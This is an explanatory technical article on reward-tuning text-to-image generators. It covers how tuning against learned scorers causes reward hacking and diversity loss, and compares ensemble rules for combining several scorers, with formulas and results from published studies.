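# Tuning image generators on several reward models at once: does it prevent reward hacking and loss of variety?

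## What are image scorers, and how does tuning against them go wrong?

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the internet, which teaches it what pictures look like but not which ones people prefer. Many developers then train it further to produce images that get higher scores from a second model, called a scorer or reward model. The scorer takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict human judgement. This further training is called reward tuning, and the generator before reward tuning is called the base model.

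Reward tuning usually raises the score, and the pictures often do look better, but it can go wrong in two ways. In reward hacking, the generator exploits the scorer's errors, so its score rises while people judge the pictures to be worse. In diversity loss, the generator settles into near-identical pictures for one prompt, or one style for every prompt. One proposed remedy is to tune on an ensemble, a set of scorers whose outputs developers combine into one training signal, in the hope that the scorers won't all make the same errors. An ensemble that reduces reward hacking may not preserve variety, so the two effects need to be assessed separately.

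### How a generator works, and how to tune it

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to real images and have a network learn to predict that noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler removes part of it, often adding back a little fresh randomness. After a few dozen steps, a clean image remains. A flow model learns the direction from noise to image, and its sampler normally follows that direction without adding randomness after the initial noise.

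Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the early denoising steps determine which kind of picture emerges and the late ones fill in fine detail. Much of the difference between two pictures made from the same prompt (pose, layout, background) is therefore settled early.

Many scorers are neural networks, so the most direct way to tune a generator against one is to pass the gradient of a finished image's score back through the scorer and the denoising steps, which shows how to change each of the generator's weights to raise the score. Doing this through every denoising step is impractical because it takes too much memory. *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about one terabyte of GPU memory for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small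 generator by today's standards, at 50 steps and one image at a time. Practical methods therefore pass the gradient back through only some of the steps.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced ReFL along with their scorer in *ImageReward*. ReFL runs a 40-step generation without tracking gradients up to a random point in the last ten steps. It then predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and updates the weights through that single step. The point falls late because scores were uniformly low for the first 15 steps and reliably separated good images from bad ones only after about step 30. DRaFT, a similar method from Kevin Clark and colleagues, tracks gradients through the last few steps. Xu and colleagues found training very unstable when they always used the final step, whereas Jena and colleagues use only the final step in DRaFT because they say it trains most stably. Tracking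 only some of the steps also biases the gradient. When Ren and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic scorer this way, the score fell during training, most severely when they tracked the fewest steps.

Policy gradients avoid differentiating the scorer at all. DDPO treats each denoising step as a random action with a known probability and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. This works with any score, including a yes-or-no check, but the gradient estimates are noisy and learning is slow. Flow-GRPO carries the idea over to flow models by putting randomness back into the sampler, since a deterministic step has no probability to raise. It generates a group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

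advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Because of the division, once the images in a group have become alike, their small remaining score differences still affect the generator as strongly as large ones would.

DiffusionNFT doesn't use step probabilities. It generates images, scores them, adds noise to the finished images as in ordinary training, and moves the network's predictions toward the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. The diffusion version of DPO uses no scorer during training. It uses pairs of images in which a person preferred one, and trains the generator to denoise the preferred image better than the rejected one, relative to the base model. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) judge that methods of this kind bring only marginal gains on the standard scores and require a lot of computation.

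### The scorers

Scorers of taste mostly learn from comparisons. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts that real users had written and had trained annotators rank between four and nine images for each. Whenever annotators preferred image A to image B, training minimised

loss = −log σ( f(prompt, A) − f(prompt, B) )

where f is the score and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 0.3 means nothing until one knows what other images get.

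PickScore was trained on choices made by users of a web app, who generated images from their own prompts and chose between them (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*). The HPS (Human Preference Score) family relies on paid annotators instead. The paper that introduced HPSv2 reports 433,760 pairs of images and 798,090 individual choices, while *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as about 434,000 images.

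The table lists the scorers that recur in this literature. Several are built on CLIP, which learned from captioned web images to give matching texts and pictures similar representations. BLIP is another image-text model from the same period. The ranges for PickScore and HPSv2.1 come from the average scores of Sorokin and colleagues' tuned generators. The ranges for ImageReward and CLIPScore also include the averages that Xu and colleagues measured on six untuned generators.

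| Scorer | Backbone | Training data | What it predicts | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | small network on CLIP image features | about 440,000 images with ratings from 1 to 10 | average rating, ignoring the prompt | mostly 4 to 7 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | about 400 million captioned web images, no preference data | whether text and image match | 0.20 to 0.28 untuned; 29 to 34 tuned, after multiplying by 100 |
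| PickScore | CLIP | over 500,000 choices by users of the web app | which of two images a user picks | 22 to 25 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 433,760 pairs, 798,090 choices | which of two images annotators prefer | about 20 to 35, after multiplying by 100 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | a revised version of the HPSv2 data | same as HPSv2 | 27 to 39, after multiplying by 100 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | about 1.17 million pairs | same, with an estimate of its own uncertainty | averages per generator from about 0 to 11 |
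| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts | annotators' ranking | −1.24 to 0.26 untuned; 0.68 to 1.52 tuned |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model | over 200,000 items from existing image and video preference sets | a preference between two images, or a rating of one | 1 to 5 |
| GenEval | object detector, with CLIP for colours | none of its own; 553 test prompts | whether the right objects appear, in the right number, colour and position | 0 or 1 per image |
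| OCR check | text-reading software | none of its own | how closely the text in the image matches the text requested | 0 to 1 |

On 6,399 held-out comparisons, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor, 54.8% for CLIPScore and 50% for guessing. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs, so ImageReward matched human choices about as often as people matched each other's. Increasing the training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy by only two points. Kirstain and colleagues report "superhuman performance" for PickScore at predicting preferences, which is less surprising given how often people disagree with one another.

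A scorer of this quality is useful for picking among finished images. In a test described in Stability AI's *Pick-a-Pic* post, human raters preferred the images PickScore selected to those an aesthetic predictor selected 85.1% of the time, and to the plain generator's images 71.4% of the time. Those candidates were all pictures the base model would have made anyway. Tuning, however, moves the generator toward pictures unlike those in the scorer's training data, where nobody has checked the scores. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) identify this as the central danger when the score is learned from a fixed dataset, because the generator ends up making images with high predicted reward but low genuine reward.

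### What tuning optimises

The standard way to limit the drift is a KL penalty. Write p for the distribution of images that the tuned generator produces for a given prompt, p_base for that of the base model, and r(x) for the score of image x. The objective is

J(p) = E_p( r(x) ) − β · KL( p ‖ p_base )

The first term is the average score. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far p has moved from p_base and is zero when the two are the same; β sets how much each unit of movement costs. (Uehara and colleagues write α for β, and Jena and colleagues write λ.) The objective has an exact solution:

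p_opt(x) = p_base(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x), which gives r(x) = β log( p_opt(x)/p_base(x) ) + β log Z, and put the result into J. The p_base terms cancel, leaving

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL( p ‖ p_opt )

The first part doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p_opt.

So the ideal tuned generator is the base model with each image reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. Suppose two images are equally likely under the base model and one scores 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, the tuned generator produces the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as often. If β is 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000, and as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring image. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the score. A one-point gap is modest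 for PickScore as usually reported, but it is the full range of a score that runs from 0 to 1.

Real training only approximates this solution. The KL divergence between two diffusion models has no closed form, so Jena and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it, the summed squared difference between the tuned and base models' noise predictions at each step. They found that the best penalty strength differs between generators. Stable Diffusion XL gave good images at a setting of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to try. Liu and colleagues point out that training computes the penalty on images the tuned generator currently produces, so if the generator stops producing some kind of picture, the penalty gives no signal to bring it back.

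### Two failures that can come apart

The solution also shows why reward hacking and diversity loss are different. The score can be written as r(x) = q(x) + e(x), where q is the judgement people would give and e is the scorer's error. Tuning multiplies the probability of an image by exp(q/β) and by exp(e/β). Reward hacking comes from the second factor, which favours images merely because the scorer overrates them. Diversity loss can occur even if the scorer is perfect (e is zero everywhere), because a small β still concentrates the generator on the few images people like best.

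Papers often blur the distinction between exploiting a scorer's errors and losing variety. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a generator that produces only a small set of images, and argue against Clark and colleagues, who had traced reward hacking to deficiencies in the scorers. Both are partly right if the two problems are kept separate. A better scorer would reduce the exploitation of errors, but it would not stop the loss of variety that comes from maximising any score.

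In their example of diversity loss, they tuned Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore with DRaFT and generated six images for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". All six scored highly, but the images lacked the variation in pose and background that the base model had shown from the same starting noise.

Sorokin and colleagues provide better evidence of hacking, because they also used other scorers and human judges. They tuned Stable Diffusion XL on HPSv2.1 with ordinary ReFL and compared it with their own variant, ImageReFL, which learns by retouching real photographs and leaves the early steps of generation to the base model. Ordinary ReFL scored higher on HPSv2.1, 39.31 to 37.00, but lower on three scorers it had not trained on: PickScore (22.96 to 23.54), ImageReward (1.475 to 1.519) and CLIPScore (31.96 to 33.59). On a fourth, a preference scorer called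 MPS, the two were level within the margin of error, at 16.36 and 16.32. In the user study, ImageReFL won 72.3% on attractiveness and 70.7% on fit to the prompt, so ordinary ReFL's extra 2.3 points on HPSv2.1 did not reflect images that people liked better.

The same study contains a case of diversity loss without a visible loss of quality. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, again tuned on HPSv2.1, ImageReFL won 74.0% of votes against ordinary ReFL on variety but only 45.9% on attractiveness, and PickScore and ImageReward gave the two models nearly the same scores. People found ordinary ReFL's pictures less varied but not uglier. However, Sorokin and colleagues also noticed recurring spots of light in the backgrounds, and the votes compared two tuned generators without including the base model.

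Reward hacking without loss of variety is harder to find in experiments, partly because few people look for it. But the formula allows it, because images with equal scores keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. If a scorer overrates a large and varied class of bad pictures, the tuned generator will produce a similarly varied range of them. For example, an OCR check counts letters, so a generator could print the right word across a ruined scene and ruin each scene differently. Liu and colleagues dealt with a related problem when they added a bonus for variety within each group of images. They reasoned that noisy, low-quality outputs would get a large bonus because they lie far from everything else, so they capped it. They give a similar warning about PickScore, whose training data still contains many sexual prompts. They expect tuning on it to push generators toward sexual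 images where nobody asked for them, though they report no measurement.

### How to measure each one

The simplest test for hacking is to check the images with a held-out scorer that wasn't used in training. If the trained score climbs while the held-out scores stall or fall, as with Stable Diffusion XL above, the gain may come from hacking. Sorokin and colleagues chose PickScore and ImageReward as checks on HPS because they were trained on different datasets and correlate less with it. The test misses hacking that exploits a bias the trained and held-out scorers share, because both scores will rise.

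Human comparison doesn't have that weakness, but it is expensive, and raters can easily mix up different qualities. In Sorokin and colleagues' study, 20 participants cast 4,800 votes. They saw two rows of images for the same prompt and answered separately which row was more varied, which fitted the text better and which was more attractive. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result can be interpreted only because the questions were separate. Even so, the answers are probably not fully independent, because a row of near-identical faces may lose on attractiveness for being monotonous.

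The most intuitive measure of diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt. An embedding model turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together. Sorokin and colleagues use DINO, a general-purpose image model, and take the average cosine distance. Liu and colleagues use DreamSim, which its developers adjusted to human judgements of similarity, and average the squared distances over 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The base Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model scored 0.647. Tuning it on PickScore with the group method described above lowered this to 0.376, and adding a KL penalty raised it only slightly, to 0.401. This kind of measure can miss a loss of variety across prompts, since a generator might vary its images of each prompt and still use the same style for every prompt.

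The Vendi score takes a set of images, builds a table of how similar each is to each, and computes

Vendi = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

from the table's eigenvalues, scaled so that the p_i sum to one. The result is an effective number of distinct images: forty copies of one picture give 1, and forty wholly unrelated pictures give 40. In the same experiment it fell from 72.7 to 36.2. Both values are too high for a single prompt's 40 images, or nearly so, which means that the calculation pools several prompts and picks up some variety across them too. Because the score can grow with the number of images, it supports comparisons only between sets of the same size.

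Two further measures compare the tuned generator with a reference set. One, generalised recall, is the share of the base model's images that fall within the region the tuned generator covers, so any change of style lowers it, good or bad. In Liu and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a sampling method called CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's representation, made images more varied than the base model's by DreamSim distance (0.781 against 0.748), but its recall was only 0.66.

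Jena and colleagues designed spectral distance to avoid this. They compute the covariance of each set's image features, take the eigenvalues λ, which give the spread along each main axis, and sum the squared differences:

spectral distance = Σ ( λ_base − λ_tuned )²

A second version uses logarithms to compare relative rather than absolute spread. The spectral distance changes only when the spread changes, not when the whole cloud of images is moved or rotated. Squaring discards the sign, so the distance penalizes a generator for becoming more varied than the base model as well as for becoming less varied. A large spectral distance therefore shows diversity loss only when another measure, such as the distance between same-prompt images, shows that variety fell.

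## How can several scorers be combined into one training signal?

Reward tuning needs one score for each image or one winner for each pair of images, so a developer who uses several scorers has to combine their outputs. Using several scorers is now common. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes tuning a generator with Flow-GRPO on an aesthetic scorer and a text-image alignment scorer together. The simplest way to combine scores is to add them, and most other rules are meant to fix problems that this causes.

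### Adding the scores

Write r_1(x), …, r_K(x) for the scores that K scorers give to image x. The weighted sum is

R(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + … + w_K r_K(x)

where the developer fixes the weights before training. The weights act as exchange rates. If w_1 is twice w_2, a gain of one point on scorer 1 makes up for a loss of two points on scorer 2. Only the total counts, so a generator can earn more reward while getting worse on some scorers, provided it gains enough on the others.

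Putting R into the exact solution for KL-penalised tuning gives

p_opt(x) = p_base(x) · exp( w_1 r_1(x)/β ) · … · exp( w_K r_K(x)/β ) / Z

Each scorer reweights the base model's images separately, with strength w_k/β. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so the overall size of the weights and the amount of drift from the base model are set together.

The weights also have to correct for the scorers' different scales. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same scorers on a range of tuned and untuned generators. Average PickScore ranged from 20.51 to 23.80, aesthetic score from 5.13 to 6.59, HPSv2.1 from 0.204 to 0.355, and CLIPScore from 0.237 to 0.295. In a plain sum, moving from the worst CLIPScore to the best would add 0.058, less than 2% of the 3.29 added by the same move on PickScore. The imbalance comes from the difference in spread. PickScore's typical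 value of 22 does no harm in a sum, because a scorer's zero point is arbitrary.

Picking weights by hand becomes impractical as the number of scorers grows, according to *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024). Four scorers leave three independent ratios to set. Trying five values for each takes 125 runs, or 4,000 GPU-hours at the 32 GPU-hours that Jena and colleagues used for each setting of their KL penalty.

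A common shortcut is to standardise each score and take the plain mean:

z_k(x) = ( r_k(x) − μ_k ) / σ_k

R(x) = ( z_1(x) + … + z_K(x) ) / K

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of scorer k's scores over some reference set of images. A z of 1.2 means that the image scores 1.2 standard deviations above that scorer's mean. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tried this standardisation with the statistics of the current training batch, as an alternative to its own rule. Zhao and colleagues keep running statistics for each prompt, so that images don't get higher rewards just because their prompts are easy. Flow-GRPO standardises the total reward within each group, but if the developer adds the raw scores before standardising, the scorer with the widest spread still dominates the total.

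Standardising has three side effects. First, as in Flow-GRPO, dividing by a tiny σ magnifies small differences, so a scorer that barely separates the images counts as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues limit this by adding a small constant to σ. Second, no standardised score among n images can exceed √(n−1), so in a group of eight each scorer can contribute at most about 2.6. Third, the mean of several standardised scores usually varies less than each score does. If four standardised scores are uncorrelated, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, so tuning on it with the same β is gentler than tuning on any one of them. A generator tuned on the mean may then keep more variety simply because it was tuned less strongly, so a fair comparison with a single scorer has to match the strength of tuning.

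### Rules that guard against one faulty scorer

The mean offers no protection when one scorer badly overrates an image and the rest judge it correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, make this point about language models, where tuning against a learned scorer runs into the same trouble. They compared the mean with two more cautious rules. The worst-case reward is

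R(x) = min_k r_k(x)

If at least one scorer doesn't overrate an image, the minimum doesn't either. It has no settings to adjust, but Coste and colleagues note that so cautious a rule can cost some performance. The uncertainty penalty in their study subtracts the variance of the scores from their mean:

R(x) = mean_k r_k(x) − λ · variance_k r_k(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the eigenvalues in the spectral distance). Images on which the scorers disagree lose reward. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5 when they used the combined score to select among finished answers, though many other values also worked. An uncertainty penalty doesn't strictly need several scorers: TextNorm, from *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, draws on the confidence of a single one.

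The two rules mean something different in the image setting. Coste and colleagues' ensemble consisted of five copies of one model, trained on the same data with different random seeds. All five estimated the same quantity, so disagreement between them was a reasonable sign of error. An aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore estimate different things. A beautiful picture that leaves out half the prompt should get a high score from the aesthetic predictor and a low score from CLIPScore, and both scores would be correct. Taking the minimum over such scorers amounts to requiring that an image do well on all of them, and a variance penalty lowers the reward of an image that does much better on one than on the others.

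Standardising also matters more here than it does for a sum, since these rules compare scores directly with one another. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 22.34 on PickScore, 5.36 on the aesthetic predictor, 0.285 on CLIPScore and 0.279 on HPSv2.1. The minimum of those raw scores would always be HPSv2.1 or CLIPScore, so the other two scorers would have no effect. A variance penalty on the raw scores, with λ at 0.5, would reduce the reward for images that PickScore rates higher, because PickScore is so far above the rest that raising it adds more to the variance than to the mean.

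Even with standardised scores the variance penalty behaves oddly. For tuning methods that pass gradients back through the scorers, every rule so far comes down to a weight on each scorer's gradient. The weighted sum uses the fixed w_k. The minimum puts a weight of 1 on whichever scorer is lowest and 0 on all others. For the mean minus the variance, differentiating gives

weight on scorer k = (1/K) · ( 1 − 2λ ( z_k − mean ) )

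which turns negative once a score lies more than 1/(2λ) above the mean of the scores. With λ = 0.5 that happens at one unit. Beyond that point, tuning pushes the score *down*. So the penalty can rank one image above another that matches it on three scorers and beats it on the fourth, which neither the minimum nor a weighted sum with positive weights can do.

Tamboli and colleagues avoid scales altogether by combining votes. Their method starts from pairs of images for the same prompt. Each scorer casts one vote per pair:

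s_k = +1 if r_k(image 1) ≥ r_k(image 2), otherwise −1

s = sign( s_1 + … + s_K )

If s is +1, image 1 becomes the preferred image in the pair and image 2 the rejected one, and DPO training proceeds as usual. Multiplying a scorer's output by a thousand does not affect the result, but the strength of its preference is also lost. A scorer that rates two images almost equally counts as much as one that rates them very differently, and a three-to-two majority is treated the same as a unanimous one. Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge this loss and argue that it makes the signal robust to outliers. Their method also resets the reference model to the current generator every 100 training steps, so the penalty for moving away from the original base model weakens as training goes on.

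Their example of the advantage is less convincing. It uses two scorers that disagree about a pair, so that their terms cancel in a weighted sum and leave almost no update. But the two votes also cancel, and since the sign of zero is zero, the pair contributes nothing under their rule either. (Their verbal description gives −1 to anything short of a majority for image 1, which would count every tie as a win for image 2.) Voting helps with disagreement only when there is a majority. It can also produce cycles. If three scorers rank three images, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, and no single score could reproduce those results.

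### One example through every rule

This example uses three images made for the same prompt, with invented scores standardised against a large reference set. Image A is garish, and its extreme colours exploit a flaw in the aesthetic predictor. Image B looks natural, and image C looks glossy, like an advertisement.

| | A (garish) | B (natural) | C (glossy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
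| PickScore | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| HPSv2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| CLIPScore | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Mean** | **1.35** | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| **Minimum** | −1.0 | 0.7 | **0.9** |
| **Mean − 0.5 × variance** | −1.12 | 0.80 | **1.14** |
| **Votes** | ties B 2–2, loses to C 1–3 | ties A 2–2, loses to C 0–4 | **beats both** |

The mean ranks A first, although A fits the prompt worst and only one scorer rates it above C. Different weights could fix this case. If the aesthetic weight drops from 0.25 to 0.20 and the other three share the difference, C beats A by 1.15 to 1.11. But A leads again if its aesthetic score rises above 5.2, and a generator can keep raising that score during training because a weight scales a score's contribution without capping it.

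The other rules all rank C first. The minimum uses only A's poor CLIPScore, so the 5.0 has no effect. The variance of A's scores is 4.94, so any λ above 0.04 puts A behind C. In the vote, the 5.0 gives A only one vote against C.

Now suppose that people shown the three images prefer B, which none of the rules picked. C scores higher than B on every scorer, so C beats B under any weighted sum with positive weights, under the minimum and under the vote. The variance penalty puts B first only if λ exceeds 20, and then only because B's scores vary less than C's. The cautious rules have stopped an exploit of one scorer, but they still follow the preference that all four scorers share, which is a bias if people really do prefer B.

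A dissenting scorer would help under some rules but not others. If a fifth scorer, trained on different judgements, gave A −1.0, B 2.0 and C 0.0, B would come first under the mean (1.04, against 0.92 for C and 0.88 for A), the minimum (0.7, against 0.0 for C and −1.0 for A) and the variance penalty. C would still win the vote by four to one. A majority rule stops a lone faulty scorer from misleading the generator, but it also overrides a lone correct one.

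### Selecting images that no other image beats

Lee and colleagues' Parrot keeps the scores separate for longer. One image *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images in a batch that no other image dominates form the Pareto set. Each represents a different trade-off, so one may have the best colours and another the best fit to the prompt. Parrot learns only from this set and gives all other images a reward of zero.

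Lee and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four scorers, for aesthetics, human preference (trained on the Pick-a-Pic data), text-image alignment (CLIP) and the positive emotion an image evokes. A language model first expands the user's prompt with extra detail, and training tunes that model together with the generator. For each scorer in turn, Parrot adds a marker for that scorer to the prompt, generates a batch of images, scores them on all four and finds the Pareto set P. The update is

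update = Σ_k (1/n) Σ_{x in P} r_k(x) · (direction that makes x more likely)

where n is the number of images in P. The markers let a user choose a trade-off after training by prompting with one of them, or with all of them together.

Dominance compares scores only within each scorer, so the selection needs neither weights nor standardised scores. But the update formula adds up the r_k terms as they are, so the scorers' scales still affect the update. The effect is small when all four scores lie between 0 and 1, as the averages in Parrot's experiments do, but it would be large if PickScore were among them in its usual units.

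In batches of 256 images, 20% to 30% survived. With four unrelated scorers, about 17% of 256 random images would be undominated, so Parrot's scorers probably conflicted slightly. The share grows with the number of scorers, because an image survives unless another beats it on every one. With eight unrelated scorers, it would exceed 70%, so the selection would discard few images.

A more serious weakness is that a Pareto set keeps images that exploit a single scorer. In the example above, Parrot discards B because C dominates it, but keeps A because no other image matches A's aesthetic score. A also has a higher total reward than C across the four scorers (5.4 against 4.6).

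Lee and colleagues' own results look good but test this only indirectly. When they tuned only the generator, without prompt expansion, the average of the four scores on the 1,632 prompts of the PartiPrompts benchmark rose from 0.325 to 0.399. A baseline tuned on an equally weighted sum reached only 0.327, barely above the untuned model, so the comparison may reflect how well each run trained as much as how each rule combines scores. The four scorers used for evaluation were also used in training. When they tuned the prompt expander as well, alignment with the user's original prompt fell to 0.167, below the untuned model's 0.232, while the other three scores rose.

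The user study is better evidence. For each of 100 prompts, raters saw images from five generators and picked the best for aesthetics, overall preference, fit to the text and emotional appeal. Parrot came first on all four. None of the questions was about variety. Lee and colleagues say the method can only be as good as the scorers it uses.

Later work keeps the Pareto idea but changes how it is used in training. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2025) extends multi-scorer tuning to preference pairs and reports better results than DPO on GenEval and a similar test of composition. *POCA* (2026) uses Pareto sets to tune generators that must render legible text, and attributes unstable training in that setting to weighted sums. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises Parrot and its successors for needing extra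 modules or relabelled pairs, and for not examining the causes of reward hacking. It moves a batch's images toward the Pareto frontier using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total distance. It argues against a single global target because the highest achievable reward varies, so pushing everything toward one goal can itself cause reward hacking.

### Tuning one generator per scorer and averaging the weights

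The other late route combines generators. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tune one copy of the base model on each scorer and then average the copies' weights:

θ = a_1 θ_1 + … + a_K θ_K, with the shares a_k adding up to 1

θ_k stands for all the weights of the copy tuned on scorer k. Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, because the output depends on the weights very nonlinearly. Averaging works here because all the copies start from the same pretrained model and tuning changes their weights only slightly. When the weights are close, averaging them approximates averaging the networks' predictions. The working hypothesis is that, on every scorer, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues prove an approximate version for a simplified case and otherwise rely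 on experiments.

One of those experiments tuned an image diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters. Both scorers predicted aesthetic quality. One, "ava", was trained on the AVA set of rated images, and the other, "cafe", on a mix of real-life and manga images. Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images and, for each scorer, discarded the lower-scoring half. They then tuned 10% of the model's parameters on the rest, giving more weight to higher-scoring images. Tuning on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model tuned on cafe did poorly on ava. Averaging the parameters of the two tuned models gave better combinations of scores than tuning directly on a weighted sum of the scores. An average with 10% or 20% weight on the cafe model scored higher on ava than the model tuned only on ava. These measurements came from the same two scorers used in training, so they show an efficient trade-off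 between the scores but not whether the images improved by any other standard.

Averaging lets the developer choose the shares after training. Weighted sums require a separately tuned generator for each set of weights, while averaging needs only one run per scorer and then some test images to choose the mix. A soup has a weakness as protection against reward hacking, though, because each ingredient trains against a single scorer with nothing to check it. If the copy tuned on the aesthetic predictor has learned to make images like A, averaging may dilute the habit, but no step in the procedure would detect it. Rame and colleagues show that, if their hypotheses hold, every weighted sum of the scorers has a soup that is optimal for it. In theory, then, the method reaches the same set of generators as weighted sums with less training, and those generators can still trade one score for another.

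The best-known weakness of averaging is that it loses part of what each specialist gained. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) addresses this by merging repeatedly. In each round, it tunes one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen generator) per scorer, merges the adapters, and starts the next round from the merged model. Untuned, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.68 on GenEval and 21.78 on PickScore, and an adapter tuned on PickScore alone reached 23.36. An equal merge of a GenEval adapter and a PickScore adapter scored 0.85 and 22.55, keeping about half of the PickScore adapter's gain on PickScore. After three rounds, the merged model scored 0.91 and 22.77. In the paper's three-scorer comparison, weighted-sum training brought only limited improvement on PickScore.

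Adapters can also be averaged in more than one way. An adapter stores its change to the generator as two matrices, B and A, which are multiplied together. One can average the products of two adapters, or average the Bs and the As separately and then multiply the results, which adds cross terms such as B_1A_2 that combine one adapter's B with the other's A. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which merges adapters from separate tuning runs of the FLUX.2 generator, found that merging helped with both methods.

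### What each route costs

| Route | Scorers loaded in a training run | What the developer must set | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | all | a weight for each scorer | one per set of weights tried |
| Mean of standardised scores | all | the reference set | one |
| Worst-case reward | all | the reference set | one |
| Variance penalty | all | the reference set and λ | one per λ tried |
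| Majority vote | all, but only to label pairs | nothing, if the number of scorers is odd | one |
| Pareto selection | all | the batch size | one |
| Averaged weights | one | the shares, after training | one per scorer |

Adding scorers increases the compute needed for the gradient relatively little. With methods such as ReFL, each scorer returns a gradient with respect to the finished image, the combination rule merges those gradients, and a single pass carries the result back through the generator. Policy-gradient methods need only the scores. Parrot does extra work in generation, because it ignores 70% to 80% of the images it makes and scores.

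Gradient balancing, the approach that gives MARBLE its name, looks for one update that improves all the scores at once. It gives each scorer its own pass through the generator, which slows training and uses more GPU memory. With five scorers, each step takes six passes, including one for the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.56 times the speed of a weighted sum, and GPU memory of 67 gigabytes instead of 59. Recomputing the balance only every tenth step brought the speed back to 0.97 times that of the weighted sum. These figures imply that each extra pass takes roughly a sixth as long as an ordinary step, most of which is spent making and scoring the images.

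Memory use is harder to reduce, because every score-level rule keeps all its scorers loaded, and newer scorers such as HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are full vision-language models. Researchers working on language models have faced the same problem. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble, because ensembles add memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps one shared encoder, gives each ensemble member its own small output layer, and takes the minimum score. This saves memory, but the members then share the same internal representation of their input. The paper cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when developers pretrain every member from scratch with a different random seed.

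## Why should several scorers be harder to exploit than one?

Using four scorers instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. A simple model of scoring errors shows how different the mistakes need to be, and why some exploits work against any ensemble.

### A model of the errors

Put all K scorers on one scale and write scorer k's score for image x as

r_k(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e_k(x)

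Here q is again the judgement people would give. The shared bias b is an error that every scorer makes in the same direction, such as overrating glossy lighting, and e_k is the rest of scorer k's error. Assume that e_k averages zero over the base model's images and has variance s² for every scorer, and that any two of these remaining errors have correlation ρ.

The mean score is q + b plus the mean of the e_k. To find the variance of that last part, add the K variances, each s², to the K(K−1) covariances between different scorers, each ρs², and divide by K²:

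error variance of the mean = s² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

Adding scorers shrinks (1 − ρ)/K towards zero but leaves ρ where it was. With independent errors, K scorers would have an error variance of s²/K. Setting s²/K_eff equal to the expression above gives the number of independent scorers that the ensemble is worth:

K_eff = K / ( 1 + (K − 1) ρ )

Four scorers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones if their correlation ρ is 0.7, and to 2.5 if ρ is 0.2. Because K_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, even a hundred scorers with ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to only 1.4. Lowering the correlation among four scorers from 0.7 to 0.5 helps more, raising K_eff to 1.6. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared bias b, however many scorers are used.

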